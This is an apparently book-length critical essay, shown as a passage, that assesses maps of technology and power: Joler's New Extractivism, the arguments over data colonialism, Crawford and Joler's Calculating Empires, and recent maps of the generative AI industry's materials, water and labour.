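The geographer Bridge (2023), in *Conclusion: Extractive Orientations*, traces "extraction" to a Latin verb for dragging out, and says it has traditionally meant removing materials and moving them elsewhere. In a tin mine, for example, the ore is a finite stock, the company removes it from the hill, the digging leaves damage behind, and most of the gain goes elsewhere. One can check whether each of these four features also applies to records of people's behaviour, text that AI companies copy from the web, and recordings of voices.

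People don't run out of behaviour the way a mine can run out of ore, because they can watch another video or say the same sentence again. Text is more like ore, since people have written only a limited amount and an AI company could copy all of it. But copying text doesn't remove it, so the next company could copy it all again.

The comparison to extraction is weakest in implying that something is removed. When a company copies a blog post, the post stays on the blog. Behavioural data often doesn't exist until a company creates it. If a man looks at a photo for four seconds, for example, he has no record of this for the platform to take.

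This is close to Arun's objection that the comparison with natural resources suggests data has a "raw" form. Whoever builds a dataset decides what to record and which categories to put people in, and she thinks much of the harm comes from the categories. She compares this harm less to stealing a community's oil than to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers, so that the residents can no longer live as they did even though nothing was stolen.

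People can lose something when a company copies their data, even though they still have the original. A caller loses privacy if a recording of her conversation with a doctor reaches an insurer. The owner of a recipe website can lose income if a chatbot trained on the site answers the questions that used to bring in readers. A voice actor can lose bargaining power, because a studio with enough recordings of her may be able to make its next advertisement without her.

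Control can matter even when no money is involved. Arun mentions Hiku Media, a project in which Māori people record and preserve their own language. If an outside company made the recordings, it wouldn't take the language away from anyone, but it would decide how to present the language.

For most Facebook users, lost income is the weakest complaint, since there was only about $18 each to share in 2015 and few of them could have sold their data to anyone else. Losing bargaining power matters more. If a ride-hailing company knows from a driver's past behaviour that she will accept a trip for $9, it has no reason to offer her $12. These losses need different remedies. A royalty would help the owner of the recipe site, but it wouldn't restore the caller's privacy. It would also do little for the driver without limits on how the company sets her pay.

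Collecting data also differs from exploiting land in where the damage occurs. Fech cites the writer Naomi Klein's term "sacrifice zones" for places that companies exploit and then abandon, often with contaminated soil. Recording someone's voice doesn't damage the voice. The harm comes later, when somebody uses the data, and it may fall on a different person. For example, a model built from the records of 10,000 people can lead a bank to refuse a loan to someone whose records weren't included.

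Digital services cause physical damage. Joler writes that every click makes a small hole in the ground, full of toxic waste. But this is the old kind of extractivism. As with the Echo's voice command, there is also no estimate of how much of the damage one click causes.

The data business resembles mining most in where the profits go. A platform can collect data in Nairobi and make money for shareholders in California. Arun describes poorly paid Kenyan workers who labelled data to make ChatGPT less violent and racist in dominant languages, though the model is unlikely to be proficient in their local ones. Klein defines extractivism as a relationship with the earth that is "purely of taking". Platforms give users something in return, such as free maps and search, so the exchange isn't purely taking, although it may still be a bad deal for users.

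### Extraction without removal

The political theorists Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson defend a much wider meaning of extraction. In Bridge's summary, they see it as a logic that operates throughout capitalism, alongside finance and logistics. Their examples include the American subprime mortgage crisis and businesses drawing value from Brazil's favelas. Mezzadra (2024) also proposes an expanded notion of extraction, starting from debates about Latin American economies that depend on exporting raw materials.

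Joler was already using their work before he drew the map. In *new extractivism* (2019), a glossary entry based on the Echo essay, he takes from them the point that extraction has always depended on labour, from colonial slavery to forced work on rubber plantations in Malaya.

Ye and colleagues, whom Bridge also discusses, offer one account of what a mortgage has in common with a mine. They describe extractivism as using control over what circulates, rather than ownership of production, to drain value that others have produced. A subprime lender, for example, takes a share of the borrower's wages without organising the work that earns them. Applied to Facebook, this account is close to the view that the company's profits are a form of rent.

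This is a better argument for calling data collection extraction, because it doesn't depend on removing anything from the ground. It also shows a problem with Joler's cave, which is both a factory floor and a device for extracting resources. In practice Facebook does some extracting and some producing. It can make money from a birthday party it didn't plan, but it also designed the Like button, which produces data.

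The drawback is that many things now count as extraction. Landlords and tax offices, for example, both take a share of wages they did nothing to produce. Bridge warns that if researchers apply the concept to everything, they can no longer use it to tell one thing from another. He wants to keep the wide meaning, because he thinks it can help people with different grievances see what they have in common and organise, but he also wants researchers to keep studying how particular extractive industries work.

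That seems sensible, though a shared word may also hide disagreements. Villagers near a lithium mine might want it closed, while most users of a social network would be annoyed if it disappeared.

Joler's map has this problem badly, with territories of extraction that run from DNA and cells through emotions and friendships to whole ecosystems. One area, "Beyond the capture", is for whatever hasn't been captured, but in the note Joler only asks whether any word or meaning has escaped. If almost everything counts as extracted, the map can't help anyone tell an extractive company from a decent one. A narrower meaning of "extraction" would be more useful, such as taking something people can't realistically refuse to give and keeping most of the gain. That would separate a company that charges for email and never analyses the messages from one that makes its money by profiling people who have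 no alternative.

### Data colonialism and the slave trade

Near the end of the story, Joler puts two triangles side by side. The old one shows the transatlantic slave trade, labelled "Slaves", "Cotton" and "Garments", and the new one shows twenty-first-century production, labelled "Resources", "Production" and "Sales". Joler writes that the slave trade evolved into today's planet-sized factory.

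The new triangle is a reasonable summary of how electronics get made, as the mineral chain on the Echo map showed. But the old triangle is labelled with cargoes, including people, while the new one is labelled with the stages of almost any kind of manufacturing. It would apply equally well to Swedish timber made into chairs in a Danish factory and sold in Berlin. The slave trade was an atrocity because of slavery, and the new triangle has no label for force. Joler does list slave labour elsewhere on the map, among the kinds of work that go into digital technology.

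The communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make a more developed argument for what they call data colonialism. Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, insist that this is more than a metaphor. They argue that European powers helped make industrial capitalism possible by seizing land, labour and resources, and that companies are now seizing human life in the form of data, which could lay the foundations for another new stage of capitalism. Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, accept that the methods and scale of dispossession have changed, but argue that the drive to acquire "territory" and resources is the same.

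The comparison between colonialism and data collection is most convincing about the excuses given for each. Couldry and Mejias cite the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who compares data to *terra nullius*, land that colonisers treated as belonging to nobody. A company that copies millions of web pages because anyone can read them makes a similar assumption. The prediction of a new stage of capitalism is weaker because it relies mostly on one precedent.

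Segura and Waisbord object that colonialism was extremely violent and data collection mostly isn't, so they prefer the term "data extractivism". In their reply, Couldry and Mejias agree that violence is a real difference, but argue that colonisers also dispossessed people through law and supposedly scientific record-keeping, and that the defining feature of colonialism is the belief of a few that the world's resources are theirs to take. They also reject the idea, which they attribute to Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, that describing data collection as colonialism can "occlude" historical colonialism.

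Their reply is right about the methods, but soldiers enforced colonial laws. People could be killed for refusing to give up their land, whereas refusing cookies may make a website work slightly less well. Joler is careless about this difference too. In *Nowy ekstraktywizm* (Joler, 2020), the Polish edition of the map's manual, he calls the upkeep of online profiles the forced labour of the twenty-first century. A freelancer may well resent having to update her profile, but the same map includes slave labour in mines, and using nearly the same term for both makes the mines sound less terrible.

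Part of the link to colonialism is historical and doesn't depend on a comparison. Arun argues that the new colonialism builds on the old one, whose inequalities still affect who does which job in the data industry. That could help explain why the people labelling ChatGPT's data were in Kenya and why children mine cobalt in the Congo. Historians could investigate this without deciding whether Facebook users in the United States have been colonised.

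Couldry and Mejias do want to include Ohio, because they think data colonialism can happen anywhere. China is a difficult case for them, and *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* uses it, among others, to argue that their idea of colonialism is too fixed and overlooks its historical roots. When a Chinese company collects data from Chinese users, it is hard to say who the colonisers are. Couldry and Mejias answer that data colonialism has two centres, China and the West. That covers more of the world's data, but it means colonialism no longer has to involve outsiders ruling anyone.

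Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, objects more generally to theories that treat digital capitalism as a new kind of system. Much of what Facebook does has a simpler explanation. It sells advertising and has competitors, so it learns as much as it can about its audience, as newspapers and television channels did. Facebook knows far more about each person than they did, but that may be a difference of degree.

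Couldry and Mejias share some of this scepticism. They criticise Zuboff for treating "surveillance capitalism" as a recent American aberration that reforms could fix. But they don't think ordinary capitalism explains enough either, because it grew out of colonialism. They quote the historian Sven Beckert, who wrote that the complete control of workers had its first great success on the cotton plantations of the American South.

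This is a good reason to include plantations in the history of management. It doesn't show that collecting data is a new stage of colonialism, or that the slave trade turned into the electronics industry. Showing that would require tracing particular laws, companies and techniques from one to the other. Joler's two triangles leave out the history in between, and he and Crawford later tried to fill in five centuries of it in *Calculating Empires*.

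## Calculating Empires (2023): five centuries of technology and power on one wall

*Calculating Empires*, by Crawford and Joler (2023), is a diagram 24 metres long and 3 metres high that shows how technology and power have developed together since 1500. Time runs upward from the sixteenth century at the bottom, and themes run along the length. The diagram has two halves, which usually face each other across a room. One covers communication and computation in nine topics, from communication devices to algorithms and hardware. The other covers control and classification in 23 topics, including education, prisons, borders, colonialism and military systems.

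Visitors to the first showing, in Milan in November 2023, entered a dark room with white drawings and text on black walls. Fondazione Prada's press release, *Calculating Empires*, compares this to walking into a literal black box. Crawford and Joler had worked on the map for almost four years. Their Echo map had followed one device across the planet. For this one, they wanted to look at technology across centuries because they were frustrated that people discussed AI as if it had no past.

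Joler says a map can't be taller than about 3 metres if people are to read it standing up. Even at that height, if the time scale is even and starts at the floor, each year takes up less than 6 millimetres. A visitor whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the floor is looking at about 1780, and the age of AI is much higher than any visitor's head.

It isn't clear how many entries the work has. In the Engelberg Center's podcast episode *Calculating Empires*, Crawford says there are over 40,000 "nodes, illustrations and stories". The press release mentions thousands of drawings and texts, and the artists' essay mentions hundreds. If there were 40,000, each would have a square about 4 centimetres wide, and looking at each for ten seconds would take 111 hours. Perhaps Crawford was counting every small label.

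Crawford and Joler start in 1500 because European ships were starting to reach and colonise distant places, and printing presses were changing who could spread information. One early entry records complaints that there were already too many books to read in a lifetime. The date is reasonable, but both reasons are European, and printers in China had already been using woodblocks for centuries. La Biennale di Venezia's *Calculating Empires* describes the map as tracing calculation "from al-Khwarizmi to deep neural nets", but al-Khwarizmi worked in Baghdad in the ninth century, more than 600 years before the map begins.

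### Genealogy and causal history

In an interview in *From Cartography to Code* (Adonais, 2025), Crawford calls the project a genealogy "very much in a Foucauldian sense". For the French philosopher Michel Foucault, a genealogy is a history of how present arrangements of power came about through events that could have gone differently. His best-known example is the prison. Reformers in eighteenth-century France proposed many kinds of punishment, but within a few decades prison had become the usual penalty for most serious crimes. Foucault traced the prison's methods partly to armies, schools and monasteries, which had developed timetables and inspections for their own purposes, and nobody had planned to combine them.

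A historian writing a causal history of the prison would try to establish what produced it and how much each cause mattered. To show that army drill led to prison timetables, the historian would need evidence that drill came first, that the people running prisons knew about it, and that prisons would probably have been different without it. A genealogist tries to make a familiar institution look less inevitable, and can do that without a full list of causes. But each connection still needs evidence, and Foucault called genealogy "gray, meticulous, and patiently documentary".

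Crawford says the map follows "lines of descent, rupture and confluence" instead of a series of great men, which is close to Foucault's idea of genealogy. In the podcast, though, she calls it "a collection of rhymes" and says that empires have always used technology to centralise power. Joler adds that the same patterns of exploitation appear in every century. Two events can rhyme even if nobody involved in the second had heard of the first, so a rhyme does not establish descent. A pattern that appears in every century also starts to look inevitable, and a genealogy should weaken that impression.

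The rhymes probably owe more to the German art historian Aby Warburg, whom Crawford names as a huge influence. In the 1920s Warburg put pictures from different periods side by side to show the same gestures recurring. *Calculating Empires* is part genealogy and part Warburg-style atlas, and viewers can't always tell which part they are looking at. Joler says he and Crawford deliberately left many connections for viewers to make. On the Echo map, a line from a smelter to a factory represented a claim that someone could check, whereas here one entry is often just placed above another and viewers have to infer how they are related.

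### From eyebrows to emotion recognition

The history of reading people's characters and feelings from their bodies is a good strand to test. It can be traced through the books and devices that Fondazione Prada displayed near the map as physical examples of things it illustrates.

The oldest is a 1558 edition of Aristotle's *History of Animals*. Crawford and Joler may have chosen it for its classification of animals, but it also has a passage on faces that treats straight eyebrows as a sign of a soft disposition. A 1664 copy of *The Signature of All Things*, by the German mystic Jacob Böhme, is about the idea that outward forms reveal inner nature.

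The nineteenth century has many more entries. The American physician James Redfield wrote *Comparative Physiognomy*, which matched groups of people with animals. How We Get to Next's *Silicon Valley Thinks Everyone Feels the Same Six Emotions* quotes the book's contents page, where Redfield compares Jews to goats and Turks to turkeys. The French neurologist Duchenne de Boulogne stimulated people's facial muscles with electricity and in 1862 published photographs of the results. Charles Darwin published his book on the expression of emotions ten years later. The Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso claimed that born criminals could be recognised by their bodies. Alphonse Bertillon measured people under arrest for the Paris police, and Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, studied heredity and fingerprints.

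The twentieth-century examples include intelligence tests, William Sheldon's *Atlas of Men* (1954), which sorted men by body shape, and a lie detector from about 1975. Joler continues to the present with software that recognises faces and emotions. On the floor below the map, the exhibition also had a 2018 Amazon patent for inferring people's physical and emotional characteristics from their voices.

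The journalist Marta Peirano followed a related path for *El País*. According to AIthropology Lab's *Power, Drawn* (2026), it begins with orthopaedic devices for straightening children's bodies, moves to hysteria as a diagnosis for women, and ends in the twentieth century, when people began to measure emotions, medicate them and make money from them.

### Influence or resemblance?

From a few steps back, these entries look like one long tradition of judging people by their bodies, and some neighbouring entries are in fact connected. The strongest example is Duchenne and Darwin. Real Life's *Lying Eyes* explains that Darwin illustrated his book with an image adapted from one of Duchenne's photographs, which anyone can confirm by comparing the two books.

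There is no such evidence that Darwin took anything from Redfield. Physiognomists like Redfield read character from the fixed shape of a face. Darwin's book shifted the scientific discussion from this to the face's movements, which is one of Crawford's ruptures. But a viewer who sees two nineteenth-century books comparing people with animals could easily take them for stages of the same development.

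The documented chain from Duchenne and Darwin to today's emotion-recognition software runs through the American psychologist Paul Ekman. According to Scientific American, Ekman published his study of seven supposedly universal expressions almost exactly a century after Darwin's book, though the timing alone doesn't prove a connection. He also edited a new edition of Darwin's book, adding his own commentary, and developed a system for coding facial movements that many emotion-recognition programs draw on.

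Bertillon's influence on Galton is harder to judge. *The Anthropometric Detective and His Racial Clues* (Kofman, 2016) reproduces an anthropometric card that Bertillon made of Galton in 1893. The card shows that the two were in contact, but Galton had published *Finger Prints* the year before, so it isn't evidence that Bertillon influenced the book. Galton's own account is better evidence, because he wrote that he first became interested in fingerprints in 1888, while preparing a lecture on Bertillon's measurements. Bertillon did influence him, though Galton ended up promoting a rival method.

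The similarity between Lombroso's and Bertillon's work is mostly superficial. Both measured criminals' heads, but Lombroso wanted to know whether someone was a criminal type, while Bertillon wanted to know whether the police had measured that person before. Bertillon's method could work even though Lombroso's theory was nonsense. Emotion recognition and face recognition differ in the same way today. Joler groups them together as products of "deep histories of wrong ideas", which is fair for software meant to detect dishonesty in a face. Software that checks whether a face matches a passport can still be inaccurate, or help a government track people, but it doesn't need a theory of criminal types.

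The polygraph and the Amazon patent are also joined only by resemblance, unless somebody shows that Amazon's engineers used research on lie detection. Even the resemblance is limited, since a polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating, and the patent is about voices. Whether the engineers used that research would be fairly easy to check, because American patents cite earlier patents and papers.

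Crawford's favourite examples need the same checking. She describes looking at eighteenth-century museums that took objects from Indigenous communities, then tilting her head up to see AI companies collecting training data. The behaviour is similar, but to show that one descends from the other, a historian would have to find something that was passed on, such as a method of cataloguing. The architecture strand runs from the Gothic cathedral, through the wide boulevards that Georges-Eugène Haussmann built in nineteenth-century Paris, partly for riot control, to spikes that stop homeless people from resting on public benches. These may well all be ways of controlling people through buildings, but whoever ordered the spikes probably wasn't thinking about Haussmann.

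### Sources and visitors' notes

The map marks each kind of entry, such as books or court cases, with its own symbol. Viewers can easily look up a book by its title or a case by its name, but a phrase like "Corporate colonialism", which also appears on the map, is much harder to check. The menu of Crawford and Joler's online version has an audio tour, all 32 topics and a page about the project, but no list of sources.

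The Milan exhibition had a library of about 30 reference books, including Foucault's *The Order of Things* and Thomas Richards's *The Imperial Archive*. Lombardi listed roughly as many for his drawings, but he was covering a few financial scandals. Thirty books can explain how Crawford and Joler think, but they are too few to support thousands of entries, and a visitor wouldn't know which book to open for which entry.

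Visitors can, however, add their own notes. Crawford and Joler show the map with two large handmade books, one for each half, and leave pencils beside them. The pages are semi-transparent, so the timelines overlap, and people can read in the books what is too high on the wall. Crawford wanted visitors to add notes like "This happened in my town", and says she and Joler read them afterwards. The books could be especially useful for local history, where a visitor may know more than the artists.

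It is less clear that the notes have changed the map. Joler said in 2023 that each new version would include reflections from the previous exhibition. But the example of a change that Crawford gave in 2025, an addition about the Venetian Arsenale for the showing there, came from the location rather than a visitor's note. Joler would like to revise the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and add new years at the top, but he says that changing anything on this scale is a huge task. The books collect suggestions, but they won't be much like peer review until the artists publish the notes and their responses.

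### Too much to read

Much of the praise for the map comes from organisations involved with it. The podcast, for example, belongs to Knowing Machines, the research project that Crawford leads and that produced the map. The most substantial outside response is *A time panorama* (2024), by the critic Domenico Quaranta, who found the exhibition overwhelming, with far too much to take in during a visit. He thought the artists could have offered something more linear, like the narrated video for New Extractivism. Then he decided that the excess was intentional and that Crawford and Joler wanted to prepare people to deal with complexity, which requires slow, undistracted reading.

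Crawford gives the same defence, that complexity is "not a bug; it's a feature". She is right that a subject like climate change won't fit into a short explainer. But the defence is too convenient, because it treats every visitor's confusion as evidence that the work succeeds. Some of the difficulty also comes from putting 32 topics on one wall, not from the topics themselves. Belshaw, in *Informatics of domination*, recommends the online map but admits he is never sure what to do with so much information in one place. The online version now has an audio tour, which at least offers the kind of guidance Quaranta first wanted.

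Quaranta also raises the objection that maps have been tools of conquest. He thinks Crawford and Joler answer it as well as they can by letting visitors choose their own route. Joler answers that critics can take over a technology of power and use it against the powerful, though he sees the irony in classifying everything to criticise classification. Neither answer addresses the fact that visitors can only read what Crawford and Joler chose to put on the wall.

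The format affects what the map includes. Joler says he couldn't skip a subject that exhausted him, such as the history of mathematical logic, because that would have left an empty patch on the map. With 32 topics and five centuries, the map has 160 patches to fill. Filling them all is good discipline, but it can also make a topic look more continuous than it was. Someone writing a book on biometrics could say that little happened before the nineteenth century.

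Resistance is the most important thing the map plays down. When the podcast's host, Tamar Avishai, asked about it, Crawford said that forms of resistance do appear, but that revolutions and revolts could fill a different map. She concentrates on empires because "you need a map of the palace before you can storm it". That may be so, but resistance also shapes what the powerful build. Haussmann's boulevards were partly a response to the barricades that Parisians had been building for decades, and without the barricades, the boulevards look as if the state built them unprompted. A genealogy in particular needs the defeated alternatives, since they are the best evidence that things could have turned out differently.

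The map also shows little of what people gained. In a post titled *Calculating Empires*, the blogger Shelidon urged readers to visit the Milan exhibition but complained that it ignored what users get from platforms in return, a criticism aimed mainly at New Extractivism. The same complaint applies to some of the older objects. The Penny Black stamp of 1840, which was on display, is part of the history of bureaucracy, but it also belonged to a reform that made sending a letter much cheaper.

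Crawford and Joler deny that they have written a complete history. They call the map "necessarily partial, subjective", and Ars Electronica's *Grand Prize*, the page for an award it won, describes it as resisting "a totalizing history". (The Milan press release calls it "incomplete, impartial, and subjective", presumably a slip for "partial".) The denial is sincere, and Joler even says that any attempt to write history is wrong. But it is hard to reconcile with a map that runs from minerals underground to outer space, and with Crawford's "always", since someone can leave out most of history and still claim to have found the pattern behind all of it.

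Even the word "empire" may reflect its time. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* observes that critics of technology, who used to prefer talking about mind control, now use the language of empire, and it gives a post by Crawford as one example. If their language changes again, critics might see a different pattern in the same 500 years.

### From Prada to MoMA

The map has been successful with museums and juries. After Milan it went to Berlin, and by the end of 2025 it had also appeared in Tokyo, Paris, Lisbon and several other cities. In 2024 it won the European Commission's S+T+ARTS Grand Prize for artistic exploration, which rewards art that could change how people use or perceive technology. The jury praised it as a corrective to "short-termism in technology criticism and art". The description of the work on the same page as the jury's statement uses almost the same words, so the praise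 reads more like an endorsement of the artists' aims than a separate assessment of the map.

Calculating Empires won the Silver Lion for a promising participation at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. It was shown in the Arsenale, the shipyard where the Venetian Republic built its war fleet, which suited its subject. Architecture is only one of the map's 32 topics, and Crawford and Joler hadn't planned to include it until the media historian Fred Turner told them they needed it.

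New York's Museum of Modern Art has since acquired a digital version. It is one of 30 works in *Full Disclosure*, which the museum describes as its first exhibition devoted entirely to information design. The exhibition opened on September 27, 2026 and runs until June 13, 2027. It also includes a work by Ben Fry, the designer who is wary of complicated network diagrams. In its introduction, the museum argues that visualisation "deals in trust as much as in truth", which makes sources more important than ever. By that standard, the missing source list is a weakness.

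### Does the money matter?

The map's supporters are an awkward match for its content. The Sloan Foundation, whose money came from a head of General Motors, funded it. So did the Robert Bosch Academy, which belongs to a foundation that owns most of the engineering company Bosch. Fondazione Prada, the fashion house's art foundation, held the map's first exhibition above a luxury shopping arcade, and the Prada Group promoted the show on its corporate website. MoMA credits its copy partly to Ryan Zurrer, a venture capitalist who has invested heavily in cryptocurrency. The map places cryptocurrencies and venture capital near an area called "Financialization of everything". The artists also list a January 2026 exhibition at Diriyah Art Futures in Riyadh, which the Saudi culture ministry founded.

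Crawford also still works at Microsoft Research. Quaranta mentions the job without treating it as a problem, but Microsoft is one of the companies with the most to gain from AI. One objection is that supporters like these could influence what goes on the map. Another is that they don't need to, because a rich institution can look open-minded by displaying criticism of power without giving anything up.

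The first objection is fairly weak. Crawford says that she and Joler worked for years without outside limits, and that the first real constraint was the deadline for the Milan exhibition. This is her own account, but readers can check the entries independently. For example, Darwin used Duchenne's photograph regardless of who paid for the wall. Institutional money was also useful, since few people could spend four years on a project like this without it, and anyone can see the result at MoMA for free.

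Patronage could still affect what the artists leave out. Of the eight patents displayed in Milan, six were listed as Amazon's and none as Microsoft's. That may be because the patents accompanied the map of Amazon's Echo, but a patron's influence could produce the same pattern.

The second objection is harder to answer. Joler would reply that his job is to help people understand these systems, and that others can then organise to change them. A museum reaches far more of those people than a research paper does. But a sponsor can be comfortable with criticism of a 500-year pattern, because it includes no specific demand to meet soon. An entry on one of Microsoft's military contracts would be better evidence of independence than any statement from the artists, and visitors to MoMA can look for one.

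## Maps of the generative AI industry, 2023 to 2026

Crawford and Joler could start their Echo map from an object that anyone can buy and take apart, but people who map the systems behind a chatbot have no such object and must first decide what to trace. Since 2023 they have taken four main approaches. Artists have drawn the industry as a whole, while researchers and workers have described particular places and jobs. Others have recorded how datasets and models depend on one another. Journalists and analysts have traced the industry's money and measured its buildings.

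### Drawings by Estampa and the Aarhus researchers

The closest successor to the Echo map is the *Cartography of Generative AI* by Estampa, a collective in Barcelona. *Cartografía de la inteligencia artificial generativa* (Albalat, Artigas and colleagues, 2024) explains the drawing in numbered paragraphs, each on a stage or theme such as scraped data, chips, water or waste. Its footnotes cite academic studies, which makes the text easier to check than *Calculating Empires*.

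In Estampa's account, an image generator learns from pictures that companies have copied from the web. Poorly paid workers, some in refugee camps, label examples and rate answers. The generator runs on Nvidia chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The hardware needs copper, for which Chile and Peru are major sources, and gold, some of it from Brazil, where 28 per cent of gold extraction is illegal. Estampa concludes that the industry rests on colonial foundations.

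As with the Echo, these links describe a typical chain, so the illegal share of Brazil's gold can't be used to work out how much illegal gold is in Nvidia's chips. Estampa also includes lithium from Chile and cobalt from the Congo, which go into batteries. Valdivia notes in *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (2024) that lithium isn't a key element in AI's supply chain, although critics have written a lot about it.

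Some of Estampa's numbers were doubtful from the start, and others soon became outdated. The collective writes that air conditioning takes more than 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, writes in its *Methodology* that a large AI data centre at its peak typically needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computers alone, so cooling and everything else take about 17 to 29 per cent of the total. Estampa also writes that computing has a bigger carbon footprint than airlines. But by its own figures, electricity for data centres causes 0.3 per cent of the world's emissions, and the total reaches 2 per cent only when laptops, phones and tablets are included.

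In 2024 Estampa wrote that a single data centre needed as much electricity as 50,000 homes. An average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so that is about 60 megawatts. By late November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's records had computers that could draw 1,037 megawatts.

The critic Horning, in *So-called well-meaning*, found Estampa's text clarifying but the giant chart not all that useful. He added that this might be the point, since the industry's confusing organisation helps companies avoid responsibility. Quaranta concluded something similar about *Calculating Empires*, and in both cases the argument conveniently excuses the chart's shortcomings. If Estampa's text explains the industry better than the chart, the chart mainly adds an impression of size. It does work as an exhibit. A Barcelona centre for digital and democratic innovation showed it as an installation until March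 2026, according to Punt TIC's *The mapping of generative AI* (2025).

Christian Ulrik Andersen, Nicolas Malevé and Pablo Velasco, researchers in Aarhus, chose a much smaller subject. Their diagrams in CTPwiki's *Maps* show image generators that people can run and modify themselves, chiefly Stable Diffusion. The diagrams separate "pixel space", which contains the pictures and buttons a user sees, from "latent space", where the model works on compressed numerical versions of images. During training, the program adds random noise to these versions and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, then a decoder turns the result into pixels.

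Two more diagrams show the organisations and hardware behind this process. A manga fan can train a small add-on to Stable Diffusion on her own drawings, share it on a website and borrow other members' graphics processors through a network called Stable Horde. She earns credits by lending out her own processor. The big critical diagrams rarely include arrangements like this, in which people choose whom to depend on. The Aarhus researchers also note that this independence is limited, because Hugging Face, a site where people share models, is a $4.5 billion company backed by Amazon, Google and Intel.

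The diagrams leave out closed systems such as OpenAI's DALL-E because outsiders know too little about them. This makes the diagrams more reliable but limits them to the part of the industry that was already the most open.

The Aarhus page also includes a map with the opposite purpose. Since 2012 the investor Matt Turck has drawn the data and AI industry as a page of company logos. The number of logos grew from 139 in the first edition to 2,011 in 2024. Harley would have recognised it as a map for a particular kind of reader. An investor can use it to find start-ups in health or finance, but it doesn't show mines or a town's water supply.

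### Water in Querétaro

Tech Policy Press' *US Critical Mineral Aggression Abroad Connected to Data Center Fights at Home* argues that maps of where materials go often leave out what happens to people in each place, and recommends fieldwork like that of Oxford researcher Ana Valdivia. She spent three months in Mexico and interviewed 16 people, including activists and people in the industry. She focused on Querétaro, a dry state that had ten data centres in 2023 and plans for 18 more.

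In October 2023 Valdivia came across a protest by people from Maconí, an Indigenous community in the mountains, who had walked for five days to reach the city. In 2006 the state government had proposed taking water from their springs in return for better infrastructure and drinking water. It then built a 123-kilometre pipe, which carries almost 50 million cubic metres a year to the city and its industrial parks. The community told her that the government had broken its promise and that the springs were drying up. One man described a four-hour journey each day to fetch 10 or 20 litres.

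A line between a chip and a data centre on a diagram could not show this. But the case is stronger against the government than against AI. Valdivia could not establish how much water the data centres used. Industry's share of water consumption had already risen from 4 per cent in 2003 to 40 per cent in 2018, and the region had attracted car and aerospace factories before it became a data-centre hub. Some of the data centres only store data, and their clients are hard to identify. Although the link from Maconí's springs to the industrial parks is well documented, their link to ChatGPT is mostly unknown.

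The article also describes a $5 million Amazon data centre as Mexico's largest investment in technology. That figure must be wrong, and the sum was almost certainly $5 billion. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $5 million would pay for about 130 kilowatts of computers, or roughly two of the AI server racks that Estampa describes.

### Following a graphics chip

In *Follow the Thing*, Valdivia (2026) studies the graphics processing unit (GPU) instead of a place. GPUs do many calculations at once, so companies use them to train and run AI models. She borrows her method from the geographer Ian Cook, who traced a papaya from a London supermarket to a farm in Jamaica. Cook could connect one shop with one farm, but Valdivia has to rely on company reports and other people's studies for most stages, so she follows a type of chip rather than a particular one.

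She starts with high-purity quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, as a source of the silicon in chips. The town matters to chipmakers mainly because they use its quartz for the crucibles in which they melt silicon. The silicon itself usually comes from more ordinary quartz elsewhere.

Valdivia's account is most useful on TSMC. During a severe drought in 2021, Taiwan's government gave chip factories priority over farms for water, which angered farmers. TSMC used about 260 million litres a day, according to its 2022 sustainability report. Valdivia also estimates that Meta used 22 million litres to train Llama 3, about as much as TSMC uses in two hours. TSMC makes chips for phones and many other products, so AI accounts for only part of its water use. Still, people who count only the water that cools servers will miss much of the water used to make the hardware.

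Valdivia's account of waste is weaker. The artist Cyrus Khalatbari found discarded GPUs in Accra, Ghana, which is good evidence that some end up there, but there is little research on how many. Valdivia also cites a study by Wang and colleagues for the claim that large language models could increase e-waste a thousandfold by 2030. This makes sense only for the small amount of waste from AI hardware. Estampa puts all e-waste at 7.3 kilograms per person a year, so a thousandfold increase in the total would mean 7.3 tonnes per person a year.

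### Workers who document their own jobs

The Nooscope calls people who label and check data "ghost workers". In the Data Workers' Inquiry, some of them publish accounts of their jobs under their own names. The project began in 2023 and revives an idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 sent French workers 100 questions about their conditions. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain that each worker chooses a question, interviews colleagues and decides how to present the answers. By 2025, 25 workers had made 21 works, including comics, podcasts and films.

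The organisers paid each worker €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours. Valdivia reports that a data labeller earns less than €2 an hour, compared with €5 for a miner in Brazil and €75 for an engineer at OpenAI.

Workers can report things that outsiders can't see in a company's accounts. Alexis Chávez writes about Amazon's Mechanical Turk paying people in gift cards instead of money, so they have to spend their earnings at Amazon. Two workers in France, Clara and B, drew a comic about playing human chatbots for the data company Scale AI. Mophat Okinyi investigated what happened after the platform Remotasks shut down thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024.

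Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated content for Meta at the outsourcing company Sama in Nairobi, interviewed migrant women there about violence and their dependence on work visas. During her research she learned that some dismissed workers were stranded in Kenya with debts and expiring papers. She and the organisers raised money that got 11 women new passports and tickets home, a more direct result than any other map in this section has had.

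The project's accounts are strong evidence that abuses happen, but they can't show how common these conditions are, because the project deliberately recruits people who are already organising. Someone who likes the job, or is too frightened to join a union, is unlikely to take part. The organisers had a good reason for this choice, since people with experience of organising are better prepared for retaliation.

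Secrecy also hides some of the links that a supply-chain map should show. Three moderators in Germany named their employer, Telus Digital, and its client Meta despite confidentiality agreements, and the organisers distorted their voices to protect them. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan worker in Colombia, published under her own name but decided with her colleagues not to name the platforms or clients.

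Many of the inquiries are about people who moderate Facebook or TikTok, not people who train chatbots. Miceli and colleagues argue that moderators' decisions also become training data for systems that detect hate speech. That connects the moderators to AI, but someone who wants to know who made ChatGPT should count them separately.

### Datasets, models and dependencies

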